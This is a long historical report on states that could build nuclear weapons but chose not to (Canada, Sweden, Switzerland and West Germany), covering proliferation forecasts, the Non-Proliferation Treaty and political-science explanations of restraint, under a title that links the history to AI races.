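# Nuclear-capable states that chose not to build the bomb, and what they show about AI races

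## 1945 to 1968: why the bomb was expected to spread, and Canada's early decision against it

In the decades after 1945, Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Japan all practiced nuclear restraint, meaning that they had, or nearly had, the means to build nuclear weapons but chose not to. Sweden and Switzerland made serious preparations first, while West Germany and Japan relied on the United States to protect them. Canada was the earliest case and in some ways the oddest, since it had helped to make the first bombs.

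The question behind these cases is whether a powerful technology will be built once someone can build it. Around 1960, most people who studied nuclear weapons thought it would. Moeed Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed official and academic forecasts from 1949 to 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority treated the bomb's spread to more countries as inevitable. The reasons for this view start with what a bomb is made of.

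### What a bomb requires

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction and makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Reprocessing chemically extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, where it has formed from some of the uranium. A state also needs a working weapon design and an aircraft or missile to carry the weapon.

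The hard part of building a bomb is producing the fissile material. According to the CIA's *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961), an intelligence estimate for the US government, a country would need between a few years and a decade to get from a decision to its first crude weapons, and would spend most of that time building and running the plants for fissile material. In his pamphlet *The Race Against the H-Bomb* (1960), Denis Healey, a British Labour politician who later became defence minister, cited an American calculation that a capable country could make its first two bombs from scratch for 150 million dollars. If it already had the necessary 20 kilograms of plutonium from industrial reactors, the cost might fall to 10 million. On those figures, the material accounted for more than nine-tenths of the cost.

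This is why a civilian nuclear programme takes a country so far towards a bomb. Reactors produce plutonium whether or not anyone wants it for a weapon, and the people who run them acquire much of the necessary skill. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) noted that the plutonium route was hardly distinguishable from a peaceful programme in its early stages. States without the bomb already had more than a hundred reactors running or under construction, most of them small research models. These states usually lacked a reprocessing plant. Many also lacked the legal freedom to use their fuel as they liked, because suppliers insisted on safeguards, the accounting and inspection rules meant to keep nuclear material in peaceful use.

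A country also needed a way to deliver the bomb, and how hard that was depended on the distance to its targets. A first crude weapon would weigh 5,000 to 10,000 pounds, which an aircraft could carry. An aircraft was enough for Israel, whose likely targets were a few hundred miles away. The CIA judged in 1961 that Canada and most European countries would need sophisticated long-range systems to reach the nearest major Soviet targets. A serious arsenal also cost far more than a token one. The 1963 estimate put the cost of a programme for one or two bombs a year at $140 to $180 million up to the first test, and of one for 15 to 30 bombs a year at $600 to $700 million. By then France had spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it on military work.

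A state has nuclear latency if it has the technical means to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. It is a threshold state if it could build one fairly quickly after deciding to. Nuclear hedging means deliberately keeping the ability to build a bomb, or reducing the time needed to build one, while putting off the decision to do so.

The CIA's view of India in 1963 illustrates latency, hedging and restraint. India had a research reactor from Canada that could make enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year, and it was building a reprocessing plant, so its latency was growing. The reactor ran on American heavy water (a form of water that allows a reactor to use natural uranium), to which the Americans had attached safeguards. India was expanding its own heavy-water production, and once it replaced the American supply, inspectors would have no claim on the reactor. The analysts suspected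 that India was hedging to be ready for a later decision. They also thought that it would not authorise a bomb while Jawaharlal Nehru was prime minister, so its restraint might end when he left office. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Peter Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, dates its covert work on a bomb to the mid-1950s. The hedging that the CIA suspected may therefore have been a slow weapons programme, since the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

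### The forecasts and how they turned out

Healey expressed the common view when he wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. Four countries had the bomb when he published this in March 1960. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested theirs years before, and France had just exploded its first in the Sahara.

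Healey had only four cases to go on, but he also argued that rivalry would spread the bomb. France had followed Britain's example, which could lead West Germany, Italy and Belgium to do the same within five years. More bombs in NATO, the Western military alliance, would make it harder for Moscow to refuse China's demand for one. If China got the bomb, Japan, India and perhaps Indonesia would have to follow. Healey thought the decision depended on politics as well as technology. He wrote elsewhere in the pamphlet that countries would build the bomb if they found it "politically worth while", and he expected that fear and prestige would nearly always make it so.

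Three years later, in *The President's News Conference* (1963) of 21 March, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. He feared this would happen if talks on banning nuclear tests failed, a condition that later summaries tend to omit. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban in August 1963, so it would be unfair to judge his warning as an unconditional prediction. It is unclear how much the ban helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because it left underground testing legal. Lavoy quotes an American intelligence committee that in 1964 thought the extra cost of testing underground was unlikely to deter anyone.

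According to Lavoy, Kennedy based his numbers on a secret memorandum from Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary. McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973 and expected many more to follow as costs fell. He also tabulated how long various countries would need to reach a first test and how much they seemed to want one.

| Country on McNamara's list | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
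|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | built a bomb secretly in 1967 |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | exploded a device in 1974 |
| South Africa | not rated | not rated | began a crash programme in 1973, built six weapons, gave them up from 1989 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | never |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | never |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | never |
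| Australia | unclear | low | never |

Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, two had weapons by 1973, two got them later and four never did. If all eight had built them by 1973, the world would have had twelve nuclear-armed states that year instead of six. Today it has nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, and two that McNamara did not name, Pakistan and North Korea.

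His estimates of motivation proved more accurate than the list itself. Sweden and Israel were equally close to a first test, but only Israel, which wanted a bomb more, built one. Among the countries whose motivation he rated above moderate, only Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) never got a bomb, and it was more than ten years away from being able to build one. His estimate for India also holds up once its qualification is taken into account, since China tested the following year. Yusuf blames the period's bad forecasts partly on forecasters who treated technology as the driving factor and gave too little weight to intent.

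The CIA did separate capability from intent. In June 1963 it also counted eight countries with the resources for a bomb, but it believed that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try to build one. Lavoy, working from a censored copy, presumed that these were the same eight countries McNamara had listed. The text the CIA released in February 2026 shows that its list had Canada and Italy instead of McNamara's Australia and South Africa.

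Optimistic forecasts were also unreliable. In a 1962 book that Yusuf discusses, the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox pointed to India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as capable states that had chosen not to build the bomb, and expected the trend to last. India and Israel later built nuclear weapons. By 1966 Beaton had changed his mind and forecast eight new nuclear states between 1975 and 1985, including Canada. A state's restraint at one moment is fairly weak evidence about what it will do ten years later.

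### Canada

Canada entered the nuclear field on 17 August 1942, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012). Britain wanted to move its Cambridge nuclear laboratory closer to the American effort, and C. D. Howe, Canada's munitions minister, agreed to host it in Montreal. The laboratory became part of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first bombs. A Canadian company mined uranium near Great Bear Lake and refined it in Ontario, and a plant in British Columbia produced heavy water. The Montreal scientists worked on making plutonium. Their first reactor, a small one at Chalk River in Ontario, started up in September 1945 and was the first to run outside the United States. A larger one followed, with a laboratory that extracted plutonium from its used fuel until 1954.

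Canada may have been the first exception to Healey's rule, depending on what counts as physical ability. Beaton and Maddox dated its capability to 1957, three years before Healey wrote. The CIA thought in 1961 that Canada could test a device within one to two years of deciding to, sooner than any other country that had not started. On a strict reading Canada fell slightly short, because it had no working plant for separating plutonium and had done no research on weapon design, though it had run an extraction laboratory and let it close. Canada still seems a fair counterexample, because it could have filled these gaps in a year or two and for many years did not.

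Canada's decision against the bomb is hard to date because it seems to have been a default that gradually became policy, rather than a single decision. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission calls Canada the first country with significant nuclear capability to reject nuclear weapons, but gives no specific date for the rejection. Howe told the House of Commons in 1946 that Canadian ordnance experts could make a bomb from the material that Canada produced. TIME's *The Dominion* reported that he doubted they would, "but that will be up to the military forces", which was not yet a firm renunciation. By 1963 the position was explicit enough for the CIA to write that Canada had "remained out by choice" and that every political party opposed a national weapon.

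The CIA listed Canada's motives as the parties' view that the country did not need its own bomb, then public sentiment and cost. Joseph Sisto's 1997 McGill University thesis, *Canada and the Nuclear Arms Race*, puts more weight on Canada's relationship with the United States. Canada lived under an American nuclear umbrella, a security guarantee (a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one) backed by nuclear weapons. Sisto also points to prestige, since Canadian governments saw refusing the bomb as a mark of independence from Washington. The two explanations are somewhat in tension, because Canada could show its independence this way only while American protection held.

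Howe spoke three years before the first Soviet test and the founding of NATO. Canada had planned its defence jointly with the United States since 1940, but it had no nuclear-armed enemy to deter. The American nuclear umbrella therefore explains why Canada stayed out during the 1950s better than it explains why Canada did not start in the 1940s. International law explains neither, because no treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons existed then. Brian Buckley (2000), in *Canada's Early Nuclear Policy*, warns against simple explanations and stresses contingency and the personalities of the people in charge. His view is plausible but very difficult to test.

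Canada was involved with other countries' bombs. The US Air Force brought between 11 and 15 atomic bombs to Goose Bay in Labrador in the summer of 1950, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons*. Between 1959 and 1964, Canada sold the United States used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium, which went into the American weapons programme's stocks. At Healey's rate of 20 kilograms for two bombs, that is enough for about 25 bombs.

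John Diefenbaker's government fell in February 1963 after a long dispute over whether Canadian forces should accept American warheads. His successor, Lester Pearson, quickly agreed with Washington to take them, according to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *The Nuclear Question in Canada*. Canadian units then carried American warheads on anti-aircraft missiles, battlefield rockets and aircraft, and the country phased out the missiles after the 1960s. This still counts as restraint for this report, because Canada built no bomb and controlled none independently. But it suggests that, in some respects, Canada gave up little by refusing to build one. The CIA had noted in 1961 that countries like Canada might expect to get nuclear weapons more cheaply from an ally than by making them.

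Although Canada did not use its own ability to build a bomb, it added to India's. From 1965 Canada exported uranium and other nuclear materials for peaceful purposes only, but by then India already had its Canadian research reactor. The Canadian campaign group Science for Peace points out that India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

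China's test in October 1964 revived the fear that each new nuclear power would prompt others to build the bomb. An American government panel, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, warned that other states were unlikely to abstain forever if the two superpowers continued their arms race. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

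The result was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). They promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and calls on members to cooperate in developing it.

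The treaty binds only states that join and remain in it. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal, which the treaty allows on three months' notice.

The treaty bans members without the bomb from acquiring one, but it allows many of the steps toward it. Under safeguards, they may enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, the two processes that yield fissile material. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a state can meet all its obligations and still be "a screw's turn" from a bomb. Under the basic safeguards agreement, inspectors work from the materials and facilities that each government declares. A government could sign the treaty, keep its latency and go on hedging without breaking any of the treaty's terms.

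## 1945 to 1988: Sweden and Switzerland prepare for a bomb and give it up

Sweden and Switzerland spent years preparing for nuclear weapons before the NPT existed. Both were neutral and had no formal security guarantee, so American protection, which helps to explain Canada's restraint, cannot explain theirs in the same way. Neither built the bomb, which is evidence against the view that states build it whenever they are able to and feel threatened.

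### Sweden

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Swedish military leaders asked the National Defence Research Agency (FOA) how Sweden might use the new technology. Its scientists reported in 1948 that the prospects were good. Sweden had capable physicists and a lot of low-grade uranium, and in 1947 the government had set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop civilian nuclear power. Under a 1949 agreement between the two organisations, FOA would study weapons and Atomenergi would build the reactors and a reprocessing plant. According to the historian Thomas Jonter's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), this meant that Sweden could easily turn its civilian programme to weapons if parliament chose to. The planners favoured heavy-water reactors because these ran on natural uranium, which Sweden could mine itself without answering to a foreign supplier.

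In November 1955 FOA concluded that Sweden could make a bomb once it had the plutonium. Its scientists planned a weapon that would weigh about 100 kilograms and contain 6 kilograms of plutonium. Making three a year would cost 250 million kronor in investment and 30 million a year in running costs. The scientists expected the work to take eight to ten years, or perhaps two years less if it was rushed. FOA later planned for 100 tactical weapons, small ones for use against an invading force.

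Jonter (2001) dates Sweden's nuclear latency to 1955, two years earlier than usual, in *Sweden and the Bomb*, a study he wrote for the country's nuclear regulator using declassified files. That date may be too early, since he notes that a standard classification counts a country that needs six years to make its first bomb as having no nuclear infrastructure. But he thinks Sweden could have gone faster if it had put all its efforts into the project.

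The plans stayed within a small circle until 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had studied physics at university and at first favoured the bomb. His Social Democratic Party was split, and its women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the bomb's loudest opponent. In February 1956 Erlander persuaded the party board to put off a decision until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the superpowers. Thorsson and a cabinet minister walked out, but the delay allowed opponents to campaign and supporters to go on preparing.

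In 1958 FOA offered parliament two research programmes. A "device programme" would employ 395 people, cost about 120 million kronor and lead to a prototype weapon in 1966. A "protection programme" would employ 283 people, cost about 100 million kronor and study how to defend Sweden against nuclear attack. Parliament chose the protection programme, which would cost about a sixth less.

Research on protecting Sweden against nuclear weapons overlapped with research on building them, because both required knowing how the weapons work. In 1960 the government forbade FOA to do research meant to lay the technical and economic groundwork for making nuclear weapons. That year Atomenergi finished a series of reports for FOA on how Sweden could produce weapons-grade plutonium, including the costs and staffing. From 1962 the government left the ban out of its instructions.

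Swedes later argued about whether this was deception. The journalist Christer Larsson alleged that a small group of ministers, officers and researchers had misled parliament. Olof Forssberg, who led a government inquiry in 1987, found that FOA had always kept within its limits. Jonter concludes that researchers overstepped the limits between 1958 and 1962, and that the government used the term "protection research" to escape criticism while work on a possible bomb continued. But he also points out that parliament had never banned every kind of preparation, and that its defence committee had the right to see the secret papers. Sweden was therefore hedging with parliament's consent, though most members probably did not know what the hedging involved.

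Over the next few years support for the bomb fell. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb, 36 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent were unsure. By 1965 only 17 per cent supported it and 69 per cent opposed it. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957 but kept them to himself, which left the critics in his party free to campaign. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959.

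The armed forces lost their enthusiasm too, partly over money. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear funds to go to the air force, which feared that a bomb would be paid for from the same budget as its new fighter. By 1965 the commander-in-chief was calling the matter political and asking only for research funds.

Meanwhile, the civilian half of the plan was failing. At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors much cheaper to run than heavy-water ones. Buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons, and it is harder to get weapons-grade material from the spent fuel of a light-water reactor. A military study group had picked the planned reactor at Marviken as the best source of plutonium for a bomb, but it then became likely that the reactor would run on American fuel under American inspection, which would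 rule out that use. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Swedish scientist that the low price had no political motive. Jonter thinks the price was presumably part of a policy of keeping Sweden from getting the bomb, which the US National Security Council adopted in 1960.

American protection also played a part, although Sweden had no treaty that promised it. In 1960 the National Security Council wrote that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or UN response. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this policy. Swedish commanders nevertheless came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden, which made it easier for them and for the Conservative Party to give up the bomb.

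Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that by then Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. It still had no reprocessing plant or secure supply of heavy water, and the two aircraft it was considering for delivery needed further work before they could carry a bomb. The project it gave up still needed several years of expensive work.

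### Switzerland

Switzerland started as early as Sweden but built less. A government commission began studying nuclear energy in 1945, with a bomb as one of its aims. In 1946 the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, told parliament that the government planned no nuclear armament. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), a military historian's study for the Swiss government, calls his statement "a rather liberal interpretation" of the commission's secret instructions.

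The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 alarmed the Swiss. On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council, the country's cabinet, declared that the army must have the most effective weapons to protect Swiss independence and neutrality, and added that "this includes nuclear weapons." No other country in this report announced its interest in the bomb so openly. The council told the defence ministry to keep studying the matter.

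In October 1958 Rudolf Bindschedler, the Swiss foreign ministry's chief lawyer, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would arm itself only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain lost their monopoly on nuclear weapons. The government did not advertise this condition. France broke the monopoly in February 1960. A month later the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, asked permission to seek offers of nuclear weapons from all three powers, and to propose cooperation on trials to France and Sweden. The Federal Council refused, and barred anyone from making such enquiries without its approval. In 1966, after China had also tested a weapon, official defence policy was that only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force Switzerland to decide. The condition had been met twice by then, so it looks more like a reason for waiting than a real trigger.

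Swiss voters twice rejected limits on the government's power to acquire nuclear weapons. On 1 April 1962 they voted 537,138 to 286,895 against a constitutional ban on making, importing, storing or using them. In 1963 they voted 451,238 to 274,061 against a Social Democratic proposal to require a referendum on any decision to acquire them. The Federal Council had argued that such a referendum would either expose military secrets or leave voters to decide in ignorance.

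Switzerland still had the option of building a bomb, and a 58-page report of November 1963 examined how it might do so. The planning staff put the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years with enriched uranium, or 2,100 million over 27 years with plutonium. By May 1964 they had settled on a first requirement of 50 aircraft bombs, each of 60 to 100 kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15). They had also considered where in Switzerland to test a bomb underground, which would need an area two or three kilometres in radius that the army could seal off.

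The French Mirage was to carry these bombs, and a scandal over its cost ruined the plan. In 1961 the government had asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 of the aircraft. On 24 April 1964 it asked for another 576 million. Parliament set up the modern Swiss state's first investigating commission, found that the government had misled it, and cut the order to 57 aircraft. The chief of the general staff and the air force commander lost their posts. On the same day as the second Mirage request, the general staff had asked for 20 million francs to look for uranium, study centrifuges for enriching it and work on weapon technology, and in June the Federal Council allowed it to employ one expert.

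In 1968 Swiss military planners were still considering a force of 400 warheads, which they estimated would cost 100 to 175 million francs a year for 15 years. The defence minister, Nello Celio, was sceptical and kept the work to two or three people. He then moved to the finance ministry, which in 1969 refused 1.5 million francs for centrifuge development. Switzerland signed the NPT that November but did not ratify it until March 1977.

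Even then, Switzerland did not fully give up the option of building a bomb. In April 1969 the defence ministry had created a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues to keep enough knowledge in the country for Switzerland to count as a threshold state in case the treaty failed. The committee met 27 times in almost 20 years, and from 1970 to 1972 it cost about 68,000 francs, including salaries. Its members several times discussed how Switzerland might buy and store natural uranium. They were apparently unaware that the government already had five and a half tons of it in a powder factory, as a magazine had reported in 1958. The committee voted to dissolve itself, and the defence minister formally ended its work on 1 November 1988.

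### Threat, politics, money and norms

In a 1996 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan sorted the reasons states build nuclear weapons into three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to deter a threat it cannot meet any other way. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians push for the bomb because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, leaders build or refuse the bomb because they think the choice shows what kind of country they govern. Each model can also explain restraint. The threat may fade, the coalition backing the bomb may break up, or the bomb may come to look disreputable.

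Sweden signed the NPT two days before Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Switzerland signed 15 months after the invasion, so a fading threat does not explain their decisions well. A better security argument is that having the bomb was itself dangerous. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, a study of the Swedish decisions, reports that the Soviets warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent. Swedish leaders concluded that a bomb would make their country a more likely target in a war between East and West, and Erlander said much the same to his foreign minister in 1961. But he could have made the same argument in 1955, when he still favoured the bomb, so something else must have changed how he weighed the danger.

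Domestic politics explains more, because in neither country did supporters of the bomb hold together a coalition strong enough to get the money for it. Sweden's coalition broke up in public when the ruling party split and the armed services later quarrelled. In Switzerland, civilian officials did most to stop the work, by refusing sums that were tiny compared with the defence budget. Jonter concludes that a bomb takes so long to build that opponents in an open democracy have time to organise. The Swiss case only partly supports this. Opponents there did organise, but they lost both their votes, and the delay mattered because it left time for a scandal about aircraft.

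Jonter also finds it hard to imagine the Swedish reversal without Erlander's skill. This view is close to Jacques Hymans's theory in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that very few leaders have the mixture of fear and national pride needed to decide to build a bomb. Erlander and the Swiss ministers, who repeatedly put off the decision, fit the theory. It explains the timing less well, because Hymans treats a leader's view of the nation as fairly fixed and Erlander changed his mind in office.

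The planners' own figures suggest that Sweden could have afforded the bomb, although Cole argues that it could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all at once. In 1962 the Swedish military study group estimated that 100 weapons would cost between 1,115 and 1,988 million kronor, or roughly 215 to 385 million dollars at the time. This was between 2.7 and 5 per cent of the defence budget, depending on how many years the work took. The cheaper Swiss estimate was less than the original price of the Mirages. Both sets of figures came from people planning for the bomb and were probably too low, since France had already spent several times as much and the Mirages had overrun by two-thirds. But a rich country could have paid even double the price. Cost seems to have mattered because particular people stood to lose by it, such as the Swedish air force, which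 wanted its fighter, and the people running a civilian power programme, who wanted cheap fuel.

The civilian programme's choice fits the argument in Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who rely on economic growth and open trade avoid the bomb because it would put both at risk. Switzerland is harder for her to explain, since it had one of the more open economies in Europe when its government declared itself in favour of nuclear arms. Switzerland also depended on American nuclear supplies. Tudda's *Reconciling Neutrality and Reality* describes how Washington insisted in 1963 on safeguards over exports of tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost a nuclear explosion, and that the Swiss were keen in 1965 to secure a 30-year supply of nuclear material. This dependence gave the Americans leverage, but Tudda does not show that they used it to stop a Swiss bomb.

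Maria Rost Rublee argues in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) that the treaty and the diplomacy around it changed what governments thought a respectable state should do. Sweden is a good example, except that opinion there had turned by 1965, three years before there was a treaty to sign. The Swedes were also helping to create the norm. Their foreign minister, Östen Undén, campaigned for disarmament at the United Nations, and from 1962 Alva Myrdal led Sweden's work at the Geneva disarmament talks. This policy began partly as a way to put off deciding whether to build a bomb, but Cole thinks the rhetoric helped turn the Swedish public against the bomb, until the country's leaders feared the political consequences of building one.

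The Swiss votes show that a country can give up the bomb without its public ever having demanded it. Nearly two-thirds of voters refused to ban nuclear weapons, only three years before the Swedish poll found 69 per cent against them. The comparison with Sweden is inexact, because the Swiss were voting on whether to forbid the bomb, and a voter could want to keep the option without wanting to use it. The Swiss voters were also all men, because women could not vote in federal referendums until 1971, while in Sweden a women's organisation had led the opposition.

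### Whether the NPT causes restraint

Both countries eventually signed the NPT, but on a sceptical view put forward by the political scientist Richard Betts, the treaty is an effect of restraint and not a cause. States that do not want the bomb sign, while those that want it stay out or cheat. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this as the difference between a treaty that constrains its members and one that only screens them.

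Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to measure the difference in 2016. Treaty members may have been less interested in the bomb to begin with, so simply comparing them with non-members would be misleading. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore used each country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year. They then paired similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they estimated that a country had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14 per cent chance inside it. If each year were independent of the last, the chance over a decade would be about 50 per cent outside the treaty and 11 per cent inside it.

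The result depends on how well the countries are matched. Two countries can look the same in the data while one government privately wants a bomb and the other does not, and governments that want one have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, which is reassuring but does not rule out differences that large. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There are also few cases, so reclassifying one or two secret programmes can change the result.

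Sweden seems to have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it was already inclined to give up the bomb. By 1968 its prime minister and most of its public had turned against the bomb, and its commanders had stopped asking for one. However, Jonter lists strengthening international norms among the reasons Sweden gave up, and signing ended the "freedom of action" that parliament had kept renewing. Switzerland was further from giving up the bomb when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, because its general staff was planning for 400 warheads that year. After 1969, Swiss planners could hope for threshold status at most.

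The treaty probably also removed a reason for a Swiss bomb by making a German one less likely. Swiss planners worried above all about a German bomb, and Stussi-Lauterburg gives West German nuclear armament, together with a collapse of the treaty, as an example of what might have revived the Swiss option. The NPT would have had this effect even if Switzerland had not signed. If restraint in one country reassures its neighbours, some of the treaty's benefit goes to states outside it, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison of members with non-members would understate the treaty's effect.

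The inspections offer more direct evidence. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the treaty and under safeguards, though Iraq may have been less than a year from a test when war interrupted its programme in 1991. Inspectors had missed that programme, and afterwards the International Atomic Energy Agency began to look for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test, which suggests that membership made building a bomb at least somewhat harder.

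Much of this depends on governments expecting the treaty to last, and that expectation has suffered some setbacks. Members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed final document, the third in a row to fail. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a main obstacle was a sentence ruling out Iran ever seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded Iranian nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

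That may be too strong. Members' obligations do not depend on a final document, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. If he is right, the latest deadlock was partly a fault in how the meetings work. But the dispute over Iran also concerned the bargain itself, because states accept inspections partly in the hope that doing so will make them safer. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that members still disagreed about disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

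## 1954 to 2026: West Germany, Japan and the protection of an ally

West Germany and Japan had American protection by treaty, while Swedish commanders only assumed that the United States would protect Sweden. Yet West Germany joined a secret project to build a bomb while American soldiers and nuclear weapons were on its soil. This fits poorly with the usual explanation for West German and Japanese restraint, which is that a protected country does not need its own bomb.

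### West Germany

In October 1954 West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, renounced the production of nuclear weapons. In exchange the Western allies ended their occupation and let the country rearm inside NATO. As Lanoszka (2018) points out in *Atomic Assurance*, Adenauer's promise only barred West Germany from making nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left open making them abroad with a partner. Adenauer also thought the promise could lapse. He later told President Kennedy that it was valid as long as "circumstances remain unchanged", and said that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in 1954, had agreed. A US government study in 1962 could not confirm that Dulles had said this.

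Adenauer's interest in a bomb grew in 1956. The Eisenhower administration wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers, who cost more. On 13 July the New York Times reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer began a diplomatic campaign against the cuts and wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in American reliability. In October he made Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, minister of defence.

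By December 1957 West Germany was working with France and Italy on a joint project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France. West Germany did not try again. Lanoszka thinks it had few ways to do so, because it was unlikely to find other European partners and foreign governments might well have discovered a purely national programme.

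West Germany then hedged by criticising early drafts of a non-proliferation treaty and building up a large civilian nuclear industry. The American embassy in Bonn reported no deliberate intention to build a bomb, but advised Washington to assume a "latent intention". In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years West German power stations could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year, though the country would have had to reprocess the fuel first.

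The United States tried to satisfy West Germany by giving it a part in NATO's nuclear plans. Under nuclear sharing, the United States keeps bombs in an ally's country and the ally trains pilots to drop them, but only the American president can authorize their use. The Multilateral Force, an American proposal for a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, would have gone further, though the United States would still have had a veto over firing. President Johnson stopped pushing for it at the end of 1964. Few allies wanted it, and the Soviet Union objected to anything that brought West Germans closer to nuclear weapons. West Germany instead got a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons.

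Hosting or sharing nuclear weapons is different from building them. A host has foreign weapons on its territory, and a sharing country also supplies the aircraft and crews, but neither can decide on its own to fire them. West Germany's part in nuclear sharing therefore counts as restraint, as does Canada's use of American warheads.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was unpopular with West German conservatives. Strauss called it a new Versailles, a reference to the peace treaty imposed on Germany in 1919, and the coalition that governed from 1966 to 1969 could not agree to sign it. Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the treaty five weeks later. West Germany ratified it in 1975.

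### How an alliance restrains

In a 2014 article, Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs offer a version of the reassurance account, arguing that an ally is unlikely to want the bomb if its protector shares all its serious threats and can deal with them. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, objects that this cannot explain West Germany. The United States shared West Germany's one serious threat, the Soviet Union. It also gave the country a formal guarantee, stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, and gave West German soldiers physical access to American nuclear weapons. If reassurance were enough, Adenauer should not have been interested in a bomb.

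In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), the paper Miller was reviewing, Gerzhoy argues that the protector also has to use threats. An ally in a dangerous place can never be certain that its protector will stay, so it wants both the guarantee and a bomb. The protector must threaten to leave if the ally continues its nuclear programme, and promise to stay if the ally gives it up. The threat works better the more the ally depends on the protector's forces. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

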